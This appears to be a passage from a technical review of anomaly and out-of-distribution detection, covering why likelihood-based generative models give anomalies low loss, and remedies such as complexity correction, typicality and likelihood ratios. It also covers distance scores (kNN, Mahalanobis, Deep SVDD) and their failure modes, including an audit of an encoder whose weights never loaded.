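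In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) propose complexity as the explanation instead. They started from pictures of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single colour. The loss fell steadily as the pictures became simpler. They also compressed pictures from many data sets with PNG and compared file size with log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for PixelCNN++. File size alone had nearly the same AUROC on SVHN as Glow's loss (7.7% against 8.3%).

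The two artificial data sets show the role of entropy especially clearly. PixelCNN++ had a loss of 8.22 bits per dimension on random noise and 0.25 on single-colour pictures. Uniform noise with 256 levels has an entropy of 8 bits per dimension, while a picture filled with one random colour has an entropy of 24 bits in total, or 0.008 per dimension. Subtracting the entropy from the loss leaves a divergence of about 0.22 for the noise and 0.24 for the single-colour pictures. The model therefore fits both kinds of picture about equally badly, even though its loss on the noise is more than 30 times as high.

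Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the divergence is so small because flows learn local pixel patterns. Each layer of their flow, RealNVP, hides some of the pixels from a small network, which predicts them from the rest. Better predictions allow the flow to reach a lower loss. With the usual chequerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly any picture. A flow trained only on pictures of clothes predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well.

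The flow has enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. One did so when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, but it then gave CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) a likelihood similar to CIFAR-10's. The problem is milder in tables, whose columns lack this local structure. On two sets of particle-physics measurements, with one class treated as normal and the other as anomalous, RealNVP had AUROCs between 71% and 88%.

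Entropy under a perfect model can't fully explain why unusual inputs get a low loss, because good models don't all fail on the same pairs of datasets. With clothes as normal data and digits as anomalies, Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVP had an AUROC of 10.8%, while a newer residual flow in Kim and Yoon's tests reached 88.0%. Kim and Yoon resized the pictures and tripled the colour channel, so the tests were not identical, but the architecture seems to matter.

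Le Lan and Dinh make a more basic objection. A probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so a detector that ranks inputs by density can rank the same inputs differently when the coordinates change. Suppose that crystals are cubes with side length x between 0 and 1, and that x has density 2x. A crystal with side 0.8 then has four times the density of one with side 0.2. If the laboratory records the volume x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), and the larger crystal has a quarter of the density of the smaller one. If it records the area of a face, x², every crystal has the same density.

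Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point any density, so even a perfect density cannot define anomalies on its own. An invertible change of coordinates can change the entropy term in the identity for continuous data, but not the divergence. Pixel brightness is an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They add that discrete data have a similar problem, since the probability of a text depends on choices such as how to split it into tokens.

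Some researchers attribute this to errors in the models instead. According to Le Lan and Dinh, a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues assumes that normal data and anomalies never overlap, and concludes that the models must have misestimated the density. The conclusion follows from the assumption, because a perfect model would give anomalies zero density and therefore infinite loss. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes any two image distributions overlap. Kim and Yoon, however, cite the 2021 paper as showing that the paradox can occur with a perfect model.

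The loss score works only if the assumption holds very strictly. Suppose one picture in a million from the normal source were a house number like those in SVHN. A perfect model would give such pictures at least a millionth of their density under SVHN, so the divergence could be at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits per picture. The entropy gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is roughly 4,300 bits, judging by each Glow model's loss on test pictures from the dataset it was trained on. House numbers would get an even lower loss than they do now, despite being extremely rare. A training set of 50,000 pictures is too small to determine whether their true share is one in a million or zero.

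Another explanation is local dimension, the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. Kim and Yoon list a 2024 paper by Kamkari and colleagues that measures complexity by local dimension instead of file size. Local dimension is likely to matter because density rises when a model squeezes the data in some directions. Reducing the thickness from 1 to 0.01 in one direction raises the density 100-fold, and doing so in 50 directions raises it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Pictures with few ways to vary can therefore have a very high density even if the region they occupy holds very little probability.

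These explanations mostly concern different terms of the identity. Variance, file size and local dimension are rough measures of entropy, while local pixel patterns make the divergence smaller than it should be. No single explanation is enough, because reducing the divergence error would still leave the entropy gap.

### Autoencoders, noise and long texts

A density model must spread a total probability of 1 over all possible inputs, so it cannot give every input a low loss. Reconstruction error has no such limit, as the linear autoencoder in the five-point example showed.

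An autoencoder can also fail in a less extreme way, by learning to rebuild generic parts that occur in anomalies too. Suppose an autoencoder for signals of four numbers stores the mean of the first two and the mean of the last two. It rebuilds a normal signal (1, 3, 2, 4) as (2, 2, 3, 3), with a squared error of 4, but it rebuilds the anomaly (9, 9, 0, 0) exactly. Any signal whose numbers are equal within each pair has zero error, however unusual its values are. Similarly, image autoencoders that mostly store smooth areas and edges would have low errors on plain pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of model, a flow trained on clothing images whose inner network could also fill in digits.

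Conversely, noisy normal inputs can have a high loss. Some of that loss comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is unpredictability in the data itself that more training data would not remove. For instance, even a perfect model of server logs has a loss of 22.2 nats on a random ID of eight hexadecimal digits. An anomalous log line without an ID therefore scores lower than an ordinary line with one, unless the rest of the anomalous line is at least 22 nats more surprising.

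In the 100-dimension example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises a normal input's average loss, excluding the constant term, from 50 to 62.5. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, about half of these noisy inputs would raise an alarm. Similarly, a linear autoencoder that compresses 3,072 pixel values to 100 numbers leaves about 97% of the energy of independent pixel noise in its reconstruction error.

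Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC rose from near zero to almost 100% once the noise exceeded only about 1% of the pixel range. This supports the entropy explanation, but the method isn't a usable fix, because they added noise only to the anomalies.

A long text can also have a low loss despite a local error, because the loss is averaged over the whole text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that copy strings of bits. It proves that if a model of a common type copies one string confidently at every length, there are other, sufficiently long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. The experiments compared a string of all zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying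 the final 1 correctly collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged.

### Comparing the loss with a background model

If entropy is the problem, one remedy is to subtract it. A likelihood ratio compares the model p with a second, more general background model p₀:

r(x) = −log p(x) + log p₀(x).

Applying the identity to both terms gives an average score on inputs from q of

E_q[r(x)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p₀).

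The entropy H(q) cancels, so the average score is positive for anomalies if p₀ fits them better than p does, and negative for normal inputs if p fits them better. The ratio also stays the same under an invertible change of coordinates, which is why Le Lan and Dinh consider it more promising than density alone.

But choosing p₀ means guessing what anomalies look like. In the 100-dimension example, a background Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives r(x) = −1.5‖x‖² plus a constant, which separates the anomalies almost perfectly. A background with a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.375‖x‖² plus a constant, which ranks inputs in the same order as the original loss.

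In 2019, Ren and colleagues trained their background model on randomly altered copies of the normal data. Serrà and colleagues quote the method's AUROCs as 91.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 99.7% for Fashion-MNIST against digits, but object that it has two settings to tune and needs both models to capture the background equally well. Choi, Yoon and colleagues report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods which train on altered inputs as stand-in anomalies fail on certain data sets, and they propose a likelihood ratio computed from a single model instead.

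Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary file compressor as the background model. If L(x) is the compressed size of a picture in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with the log-likelihood also per dimension. A single-colour picture has a low loss but also a tiny file, so the two largely cancel. With Glow and the FLIF compressor, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. Nothing needs extra training.

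However, the correction depends on a good compressor. When Glow was trained on images of clothes and tested on digits, AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. The correction also helps less with anomalies that resemble the training data. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, AUROC was 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++.

Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that input complexity strongly affects the models' likelihood bound, especially the terms for low noise levels. This is consistent with light noise destroying only fine texture, which simple pictures lack. The paper proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on other generative models.

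### Flagging losses that are too low

Another remedy is to flag unusually low losses as well as high ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that normal inputs lie in a model's typical set, where the loss is close to its average, not necessarily where the density is highest. The test for a single input can simply measure how far its loss is from the average normal loss. In the 100-dimension example, this separates the anomalies almost perfectly, since their loss of about 12.5 is more than five standard deviations below the normal average of 50.

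The test cannot detect anomalies that have an ordinary loss. In the same example, a vector with one coordinate equal to 10 and 99 equal to 0 has a loss exactly 50 above the constant. Its typical distance to normal inputs is also the same as a normal input's. Serrà and colleagues tried the two-sided test with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC was 84.5% on SVHN but 45.8% on CelebA, where the plain loss had reached 62.1%. CelebA's faces have losses near the middle of CIFAR-10's range, so ignoring the direction of the difference discarded useful information.

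In 2026, Kim and Yoon compared these remedies on the same residual flow. The table gives AUROC in per cent for seven of their ten pairs. The method in the last column doesn't use a flow. It scores a test picture by the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and a stored normal one. The embeddings come from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

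| Normal data / anomalies | Plain loss | Complexity correction | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 1.6 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 63.5 | 62.5 | 36.3 | 70.2 | 98.9 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 18.3 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 88.0 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 97.2 | 94.5 |
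| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 97.9 | 34.1 | 96.9 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

All three remedies greatly improve detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but each worsens detection on at least one other pair. The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio turn a nearly perfect detector of clothes among digits into one that is worse than chance. Someone building a detector without labelled anomalies would not know whether a remedy would help or hurt.

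### Changing the network or its input

Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make the flow less general. They put a narrow bottleneck in the networks that predict hidden pixels, so the networks could no longer simply pass on their input. This worked on Fashion-MNIST, where bottlenecks of 10 or 50 numbers gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothes without changing the likelihood of clothes. On CelebA the ranking improved, but SVHN images still got a slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

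They also changed the masks. Hiding half of the picture removes the neighbouring pixels, but later layers still predicted the hidden half almost perfectly, because earlier layers had copied information about it into the visible half. A mask that moves around four quarters of the picture makes this harder. With this mask, the model gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits, but still gave CelebA a slightly lower one than SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that neither change fully solves the problem.

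Training RealNVP on embeddings instead of pixels had a larger effect. With embeddings from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6.0% to 73.3%. With CelebA as normal data, it was 99.99% for both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The improvement came mainly from using an encoder that had already learned to tell objects apart, not from having fewer numbers to model, since the embeddings still had 1,792 dimensions.

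Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, also relies on a pretrained encoder. It adds more noise to pictures whose embeddings are less similar to the normal ones, then scores the noisy picture by the flow's loss. AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 99.2%. It was 99.4% when they discarded the picture and gave the flow only the noise, and 99.5% when they used the similarity alone, so the flow added nothing to the embedding on this pair. When they replaced the real similarities with artificial ones that had an AUROC of only 76%, adding the flow's loss raised it to between 78% and 82%, with SVHN as normal data.

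## How to score an input by distance, and how that fails

In Kim and Yoon's tests, comparing embeddings from a frozen network beat a flow's plain loss on all seven pairs of data sets. This distance score needs only one pass of each normal input through the encoder. The detector stores all the embeddings, or a summary such as their mean, and measures how far each test embedding is from what it stored.

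The threshold can come from the stored data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each stored embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour, and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share of these distances exceeds it. The neighbour search has to exclude the embedding itself, which would otherwise count as its own nearest neighbour at distance 0. If the encoder was trained on the stored inputs, held-out normal data give a safer threshold, because training may have drawn the stored embeddings closer together than those of new inputs will be.

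### kNN distance as an estimate of density

Let z₍ₖ₎ be the stored embedding that is k-th nearest to the test embedding z. The kNN distance is

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

A ball of this radius around z contains k of the n stored embeddings. In D dimensions its volume is c_D·rₖᴰ, where c_D is a constant. Dividing the share of the data in the ball by its volume gives an estimate of the density of normal embeddings at z:

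p̂(z) = k / (n·c_D·rₖ(z)ᴰ), so log p̂(z) = constant − D log rₖ(z).

For example, suppose a store holds 1,000 embeddings in two dimensions and the tenth neighbour of z is 0.1 away. Then 1% of the data lies within an area of 0.031, and the estimated density is 0.32. If the tenth neighbour were 0.2 away, the area would be four times as large and the density 0.08. The estimate assumes the density is roughly constant inside the ball, so k should be a small fraction of n.

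The estimated log density always falls as rₖ rises, so ranking inputs by kNN distance is the same as ranking them by estimated density. The density value itself is hardly usable, because with D = 512, a neighbour distance only 1% larger implies a density about 160 times lower.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proves that a threshold on kNN distance makes the same decisions as the best classifier based on the estimated densities. The proof assumes that anomalies are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region of normal data. The narrow Gaussian in the 100-dimension example violates this assumption, because its anomalies all lie closer to the normal data than new normal inputs do.

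Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores also applies to distance scores, because density depends on the coordinates and the encoder determines the coordinates. A kNN distance measures how rare an embedding is, and the encoder determines whether that rarity is related to the anomalies of interest.

### Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the store with two summaries, the mean μ of the normal embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they spread in each direction:

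d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. A test embedding 4 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance d of 1 if it lies along the wide direction and 4 if along the narrow one. The negative log density of a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings is half of d² plus a constant, so Mahalanobis distance is also a density score.

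A single Gaussian describes data with several clusters poorly. If half of the normal embeddings lie near −5 on a line and half near 5, a test embedding at 0 is far from all the normal data but exactly at the mean. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible, while its kNN distance is about 5. When the normal data have class labels, the usual remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest class mean. But when Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier's embeddings are Gaussian within each class, they rejected that hypothesis.

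The difference matters most when the normal data has many classes. Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same classifier, using photographs from other collections as anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, average FPR95 was 29.15% for kNN distance and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, AUROC was 84.4% for kNN distance and 55.5% for Mahalanobis distance, which is barely above chance. Despite its worse average on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets of anomalies in the conference version of the paper, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% against 24.53% for kNN distance.

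Σ can also be hard to estimate. For embeddings of 2,048 numbers, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the measured covariance has no inverse if there are fewer normal inputs than dimensions. A common remedy, the Ledoit–Wolf estimate, blends the measured covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix.

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, credit to a 2023 paper by Ren and colleagues, subtracts the distance to a broader background collection with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

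d²_rel(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

Apart from a constant, this score is twice the log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, so it applies the previous section's remedy to embeddings instead of inputs. Contributions from directions in which the normal data and the background vary alike largely cancel. Choosing the background again requires guessing what anomalies look like.

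### Normalising the embeddings

Dividing each embedding by its length puts all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. For two unit vectors,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so after normalising, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity pick the same neighbours and give the same ranking by k-th neighbour.

Sun and colleagues found that kNN distance performed poorly on raw classifier embeddings but worked after the embeddings were normalised to length 1. On ImageNet, skipping normalisation raised FPR95 from 38.5% to about 99%. Raw distance fails because normal images tend to get longer embeddings than anomalies, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a normal test embedding and its nearest stored neighbour both have length 15 and lie 40° apart. The distance between them is 10.3. An anomaly of length 5 that lies 80° from a stored embedding of length 5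 is only 6.4 away. After normalising, the distances are 0.68 for the normal input and 1.29 for the anomaly, so the anomaly correctly gets the higher score.

Normalising discards a code's length, which sometimes reveals an anomaly. In the five-point example, the codes have one dimension, so every code except 0 becomes 1 or −1. The far anomaly A = (6, 6) then has the same code as (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the detector misses it. A builder can keep the length as a separate score and check it alongside the distance.

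### The number of neighbours and the size of the store

With k = 1, the score depends on a single stored embedding. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to any one embedding, but any legitimate group with fewer than k members starts to look anomalous. If a factory has 30 stored pictures of a rare but valid part and k is 50, the 50th nearest neighbour of a new picture of that part is a picture of something else.

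Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Using the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours instead of the distance to the k-th made little difference.

The best k shrinks with the store, because k/n is the share of the data inside the ball. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10, and average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Scoring an image took 10.5 milliseconds with the full store and 7.0 with the small one, which is as fast as reading the classifier's confidence. Memory use shrinks more, from about 8 gigabytes for a million embeddings of 2,048 four-byte numbers to 80 megabytes for 1% of them. A random sample this small suits large classes, but it would probably leave out most of a group of 30.

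Other simple detectors can do much worse than kNN on the same embeddings. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, Sun and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.9% for kNN distance, 93.5% for local outlier factor (which compares an input's density with that of its neighbours), 83.1% for PCA and 65.2% for a one-class support vector machine. Reiss and colleagues, however, wrote in 2022 that most density estimators achieve very similar results. The difference in normal data probably explains much of the disagreement. Reiss and colleagues usually treated one class as normal, while Sun and colleagues had ten, and several of the weaker detectors are meant for a single class. Sun and colleagues also ran each competitor with only one fixed setting.

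### Layers, tokens and patches

A deep network produces a vector at every layer, and the last one is not always the best for detecting anomalies. Contrastive training usually adds a small network, the projection head, on top of the encoder. Sun and colleagues got better results with the 2,048-number vector that enters the head than with the 128-number vector that leaves it, on every set of anomalies they tested, probably because the head discards information.

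Language models also produce a vector for each token, and a common practice is to keep only the last-layer vector of a special token placed at the start of the text. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested alternatives with RoBERTa, a masked language model that they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used newsgroup posts as the anomalies and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. The usual vector gave an AUROC of 90.5%, averaging over all tokens in the last layer gave 93.2%, and averaging over all tokens in all layers gave 99.99%.

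The gain depends on the kind of anomaly. With film reviews from a different collection, which differ in length and style, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. With news on unfamiliar topics, it rose only from 83.4% to 83.8%. Averaging seems to restore general features of the text that the last layer lost during fine-tuning for sentiment. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a sentence's length from its embedding. The classifiers were 91.3% accurate with the full average and 48.6% accurate with the usual vector. The best selection of layers was only 0.3 points better than using all of them, and finding it required labelled anomalies.

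For pictures, the detector can store an embedding for each patch and compare each test patch with the stored ones. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this with a network that labels each region of a street scene or similar image, and scores every location by its mean distance to the k nearest reference features. Plain Euclidean distance worked best among those tested. The scores form a map of where the picture looks unusual. Working with patches takes more storage and computation. With 196 patches per picture, 1,000 normal pictures produce 196,000 stored embeddings, and each test picture needs 196 searches.

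### Deep SVDD, where the loss is a distance

The encoders so far learned some other task first. Deep SVDD (2018) instead trains the encoder φ to place embeddings of normal data near a fixed centre c. As *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) explains, ‖φ(x) − c‖² is both the loss and the anomaly score. The centre is usually the mean embedding of normal data, computed before training.

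A "soft-boundary" version adds a sphere of radius R around the centre, with the loss

ℓ(x) = νR² + max(0, ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²).

Here the loss and the score differ, because every input inside the sphere has the same loss, while the score is the input's distance to c. For a given network, the R that minimises the average loss leaves a fraction ν of the training data outside the sphere.

According to *One-Class Classification* (2021), three design choices make it easy for both versions to collapse, meaning that the network sends every input to c. If the layers have bias terms (constants added to their outputs), the network can set all its weights to zero and still output c. If training can move the centre, the network can collapse by setting both the weights and the centre to zero. Bounded activation functions, meaning those with an upper limit, can also contribute, since a unit stuck at its limit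 acts as a constant. Deep SVDD therefore fixes the centre and avoids bias terms and bounded activations. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead adds a penalty based on injected noise, so that designers can use these components again. Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on this loss carries the same risk.

Even without collapse, pulling normal data together removes from the embedding the directions in which they vary. In the five-point example, with the encoder φ(x, y) = x − y and the centre at 0, all five normal points have a loss of 0. So does A = (6, 6), while B = (0.5, −0.5) has a loss of 1. Scoring by this distance therefore misses A and catches B, the reverse of scoring by distance on the autoencoder's code. The loss is always twice the autoencoder's squared error, so the two rank points in the same order.

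### Noise in irrelevant directions

A Euclidean distance adds up the differences in all directions, including those unrelated to the anomaly. Suppose anomalies differ from normal inputs by 3 in one coordinate that is constant in normal data, which adds 9 to the squared distance. Suppose also that every embedding has m other coordinates of pure noise, each with variance 1. The difference between two embeddings has variance 2 in each of these coordinates, and its square has variance 8, so the noise in the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8m).

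With 2 noise coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, compared with the gap of 9, and the squared distance to a random stored embedding has an AUROC of about 95%. With 200 noise coordinates, the standard deviation is 40 and the AUROC falls to about 56%. Averaging over a large store removes the stored embeddings' share of the noise, but the test embedding's own noise still has a standard deviation of 20, so the AUROC rises only to about 62%.

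Mahalanobis distance would solve this particular problem, since it divides by the spread in each direction and the relevant coordinate has none. It can't help if that coordinate varies as much as the others. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse this case with d coordinates, all of variance 1, and anomalies shifted by Δ in one of them. For large d, they show that

detection rate ≈ false-alarm rate + Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd),

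where y is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean. The advantage over guessing shrinks as 1/√d. With a shift of 3, a 5% false-alarm rate and 2,048 dimensions, the detector would catch about 6.5% of anomalies. Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and the effective number of dimensions is smaller.

The same pattern appears in a small medical table, with healthy patients as normal data and diabetic patients as anomalies. Reiss and colleagues added its eight attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. The AUROC of kNN distance rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each later one. Mai, Davies and Griffin also blame irrelevant directions for poor results on 26 tabular data sets.

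One symptom is that a classifier trained on labelled anomalies can separate normal embeddings from anomalous ones when distance can't. Reiss and colleagues compared the two methods on embeddings from a frozen DINO network, treating one value of an attribute as normal and the others as anomalous. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Pictures | Attribute that defines the anomaly | kNN distance | Linear classifier trained with anomalies |
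|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered cars | Car model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Rendered cars | Camera elevation | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Posed faces | Identity | 100 | 100 |
| Posed faces | Expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Celebrities | Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Celebrities | Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

DINO's embeddings clearly contain information about expressions and beards, but those features contribute too little to the distance. The classifier does well because it can learn to give the irrelevant directions no weight.

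Without labelled anomalies, the builder has to supply the weights in some other way. One way is to use relative Mahalanobis distance, in which independent noise coordinates with the same mean and variance in both collections cancel exactly. Another is to fine-tune the encoder to classify the normal data by the attribute that matters. Reiss and colleagues tried this on a harder version of the task, in which one value is anomalous and all the others are normal. For facial expressions, kNN distance had an AUROC of 70.8% after this training, compared with at most 54.8% for the methods that got no labels. The labels must describe the attribute that matters. For unfamiliar car models, AUROC was 96.8% after training on car models but 67.1% after training on the cars' orientation, which was lower than the 87.9% from an ordinary ImageNet network with no extra training.

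### Averages that hide the anomaly

Hofmann and colleagues show with a two-token example how averaging embeddings can hide an anomaly. Each normal text has token embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has them near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. The individual tokens are easy to separate, because each anomalous token is about 2 away from any normal one.

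Comparing tokens one by one can also miss anomalies. A text with both tokens near (1, 1) is anomalous, but each token looks normal on its own. Comparing averages detects this anomaly, because the text's average lies near (1, 1), about 1.41 from the average of a normal text. Using both scores would catch both anomalies.

A milder version of the problem is dilution, which also affects average losses. In a text of 50 tokens, one token embedding that is 10 units out of place moves the average by only 0.2. If the coordinates of normal tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, those of the average vary with a standard deviation of 0.14. The odd token is then ten standard deviations out, but it shifts the average by only 1.4 standard deviations. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose newsgroup posts differ from film reviews in nearly every sentence. A detector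 affected by dilution finds foreign documents but misses local faults.

Hofmann and colleagues propose fixing this with AP-OOD, which uses a weighted average of the tokens. It learns a vector w from the normal data and gives larger weights to tokens that match w more closely. In the two-token example, w settles near (1, 1). The weighted average of a normal text is then also close to (1, 1), so its dot product with w is about 2. Both tokens of an anomalous text have a dot product of about 0 with w, so any weighted average of them does too. With several such vectors and all weights equal, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the average. AP-OOD also beat plain averaging on real texts given to a summarising model.

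### An embedding without the attribute that matters

Sometimes the embedding lacks the information needed to detect an anomaly, and then even a classifier trained on labelled anomalies does badly. When Reiss and colleagues trained a contrastive network from scratch on the normal faces alone, kNN distance had an AUROC of 53.8% on unusual expressions. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached only 66.0%, compared with 89.2% for one trained on DINO's embeddings.

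The training task often determines which differences are lost in the embedding. If a contrastive network was trained to match pictures with their horizontal flips, distances between its embeddings can't be expected to reveal a part mounted the wrong way round. Masked autoencoders have a different bias. Reiss and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of several pictures and found that a masked autoencoder mostly matched them by colour, while DINO matched them by content. They suggest that training a model to fill in missing patches rewards capturing local detail more than identifying the object.

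More normal data or a larger network can't determine which attributes should count. In the 2022 paper, Reiss and colleagues imagine two companies that look for anomalies in pictures of cars, one to find new car models and the other to find unusual driving. What one company wants to detect would be a false alarm for the other, even if both have the same normal data. Reiss and colleagues call the right representation "unidentifiable" without further guidance, because the normal data gives no reason to prefer one company's answer over the other's.

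Inspecting an input's nearest neighbours is a quick way to check which attributes affect the distance. If the nearest stored pictures to an ordinary car share its background and lighting but not its shape, the score will mostly flag unusual backgrounds. The builder can then choose an encoder whose training task depended on the relevant attribute, or remove the irrelevant content before embedding. Reiss and colleagues tested the second option on photographs of vehicles, with bicycles as the anomalies. Cropping the pictures to the object raised DINO's AUROC from 61.5% to 73.4%. They also describe a method, RedPANDA, that uses labels for the attributes to ignore and tries to learn an embedding that excludes those attributes. This needs no description of the anomalies, but such labels are often unavailable, and labelling the relevant attribute as irrelevant by mistake would remove the signal.

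### Anomalies in the stored data

According to *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the problem of unnoticed anomalies in supposedly normal data is largely unsolved, partly because the amount of contamination varies so much between data sets.

Anomalies in the store affect kNN distance only for inputs close to them. If the store contains five pictures of the same kind of crack, a new picture of that crack has five close neighbours, and with k = 5 or less the detector accepts it. With k = 6, the sixth neighbour is farther away, so the detector flags the crack. A detector with this problem works in general but repeatedly misses one kind of fault, and the neighbours of a missed example will show the cause. Raising k helps, but it also raises the scores of normal inputs from small groups. Deleting the stored embeddings with the largest kNN distances removes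 isolated anomalies but leaves clusters of them.

Anomalies among the stored inputs distort every Mahalanobis distance, because every stored input affects the mean and the covariance. Suppose 95% of the embeddings on a line have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% are anomalies at 10. The overall mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so an anomaly at 10 has a distance of 4.0 instead of 10. If 20% are anomalies, the distance is only 2.0. Statisticians call this masking. Robust estimates of the mean and covariance reduce it by giving little weight to the most distant points.

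When the encoder also trains on the contaminated data, it can learn to embed the anomalies as if they were normal. The standard Deep SVDD loss averages the squared distance to the centre over all training inputs, and *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) notes that the method assumes they are all normal. The soft-boundary version lets a share ν of them lie outside the sphere, but this only partly solves the problem, because those inputs still add to the loss and training still pulls them towards the centre.

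### An encoder whose weights never loaded

A distance score can look good even if the encoder has learned nothing. Sánchez Andreu withdrew the main claim of his earlier paper for this reason in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (August 2026). He had reported that an image network trained on disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors could recognise worn bearings from their vibrations far better than the same architecture trained on ImageNet.

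The saved file held the network's weights inside a larger record that also contained settings and class names. If a program passes the whole record to the loading function with mismatches allowed, the function finds none of the 311 entries it needs but raises no error, and the network keeps its random starting weights. Sánchez Andreu's saved embeddings had lengths of around 10⁻¹², like those from freshly initialised networks of this type. The ImageNet embeddings had a typical length of 15, and the correctly loaded network gave lengths near 7 even for blank inputs. The original script is lost, so he infers the loading error from this evidence and does not claim to have proved it.

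The fault didn't show in the score because Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying every embedding by 10⁻¹² multiplies z − μ by 10⁻¹² and Σ⁻¹ by 10²⁴, and these factors cancel because z − μ appears twice in the formula. Normalised kNN distance would also have hidden the fault, and raw kNN distance would have shrunk without changing the ranking. Detection AUROC, given here in per cent for three bearing test runs, looked excellent in two.

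| Features, all scored by Mahalanobis distance | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with apparently random weights | 70.2 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Same architecture trained on ImageNet | 53.8 | 99.7 | 65.2 |
| Ten standard vibration statistics | 71.6 | 99.6 | 84.9 |

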